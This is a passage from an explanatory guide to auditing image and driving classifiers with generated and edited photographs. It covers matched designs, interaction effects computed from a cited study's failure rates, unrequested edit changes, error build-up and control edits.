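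Checking pictures one at a time can't reveal that a whole group is too uniform. Metzen and colleagues also tested whether networks would mistake people for apes, as a commercial photo service once did. When forced to choose between the two, one network made this mistake for up to 25% of the pictures in some groups, including a group of old African men with long hair. The generated men looked rather alike, so Metzen and colleagues presume the error affects a narrower group than the caption describes.

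### Editing photographs instead of drawing new ones

Image editors change an existing photograph according to an instruction, such as "make the sky grey and overcast". They suit the matched design because the vehicle, street and viewpoint come from a real scene.

*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) tested driving and rover networks this way, using the image editor Qwen-Image-Edit-2511. One requirement was that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is close ahead in its lane, and another was that a car in the leftmost lane must not steer left. For each requirement, the study took 100 pictures on which the network behaved correctly and made ten edited versions of each picture for each change. Automatic checks found that an average of 93.4% of the edited pictures still showed the situation in the requirement.

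Mozumder and colleagues report failure rates for single and joint changes but don't compute interactions. The interactions are easy to calculate from those rates because the network classified every starting picture correctly, so the failure rate with neither change is zero.

| Changes | First alone | Second alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead green; vehicle ahead a truck | 39.7% | 10.5% | 25.5% | −24.7 points |
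| Different lighting; traffic-light pole changed | 29.1% | 26.7% | 51.3% | −4.5 points |

They conclude from results like the second row that combined changes amplify the network's weakness. The joint change does have a higher failure rate than either change alone, but the rate is slightly lower than the sum of the two separate rates. With only 100 source pictures, the standard error could be as large as 8 points, so this row is compatible with no interaction. In the first row, the interaction is clearly negative. A green truck caused fewer failures than other green vehicles did, so two risky changes are not always worse than one.

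Image editors also change things they weren't asked to change. *CoCoEdit* (2026) describes a conflict between carrying out the edit well and leaving the rest of the picture alone. He, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *From Evaluation to Evolution*, compared 15 editor set-ups, using a checklist for each task. GPT-Image-2 had the best overall score for single pictures, 4.08 out of 5, but 48.9% of its 644 results that scored at least 4 failed badly on at least one checklist item. Most of those instructions were long and asked for several changes at once, so asking only for a grey sky should be easier.

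The auditor can measure unrequested changes by marking the region that is supposed to change and comparing the pixels outside it before and after the edit, as *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing* (2026) does. For the light, this region is small, so nearly all of the image should stay the same. For the sky, some pixels outside the region should also change, because the shadows should soften.

Errors build up over successive edits, so it also helps to make each version directly from the original photograph, using a single instruction when a version needs both changes. In *ACEdit* (2026), a judge rated how well pictures had kept the content that wasn't meant to change after ten edits in a row. The base editor scored 3.03 out of 5 and the improved one 3.85.

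If any of the four versions of a scene fails a check, the auditor should drop the whole scene to keep the groups matched. If each version passes 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 41% of the scenes remain, and the auditor needs about 980 photographs to get 400 complete sets.

Editing may leave traces that affect the classifier even when a person can't see them, so all four versions should go through the editor, including the one that keeps the original light and sky. The auditor can also add a control edit that ought to make no difference, such as repainting a shop front in the background. If that edit changes the label in 10% of the scenes, and turning the sky grey changes it in about as many, the result is no evidence that the classifier uses the sky.
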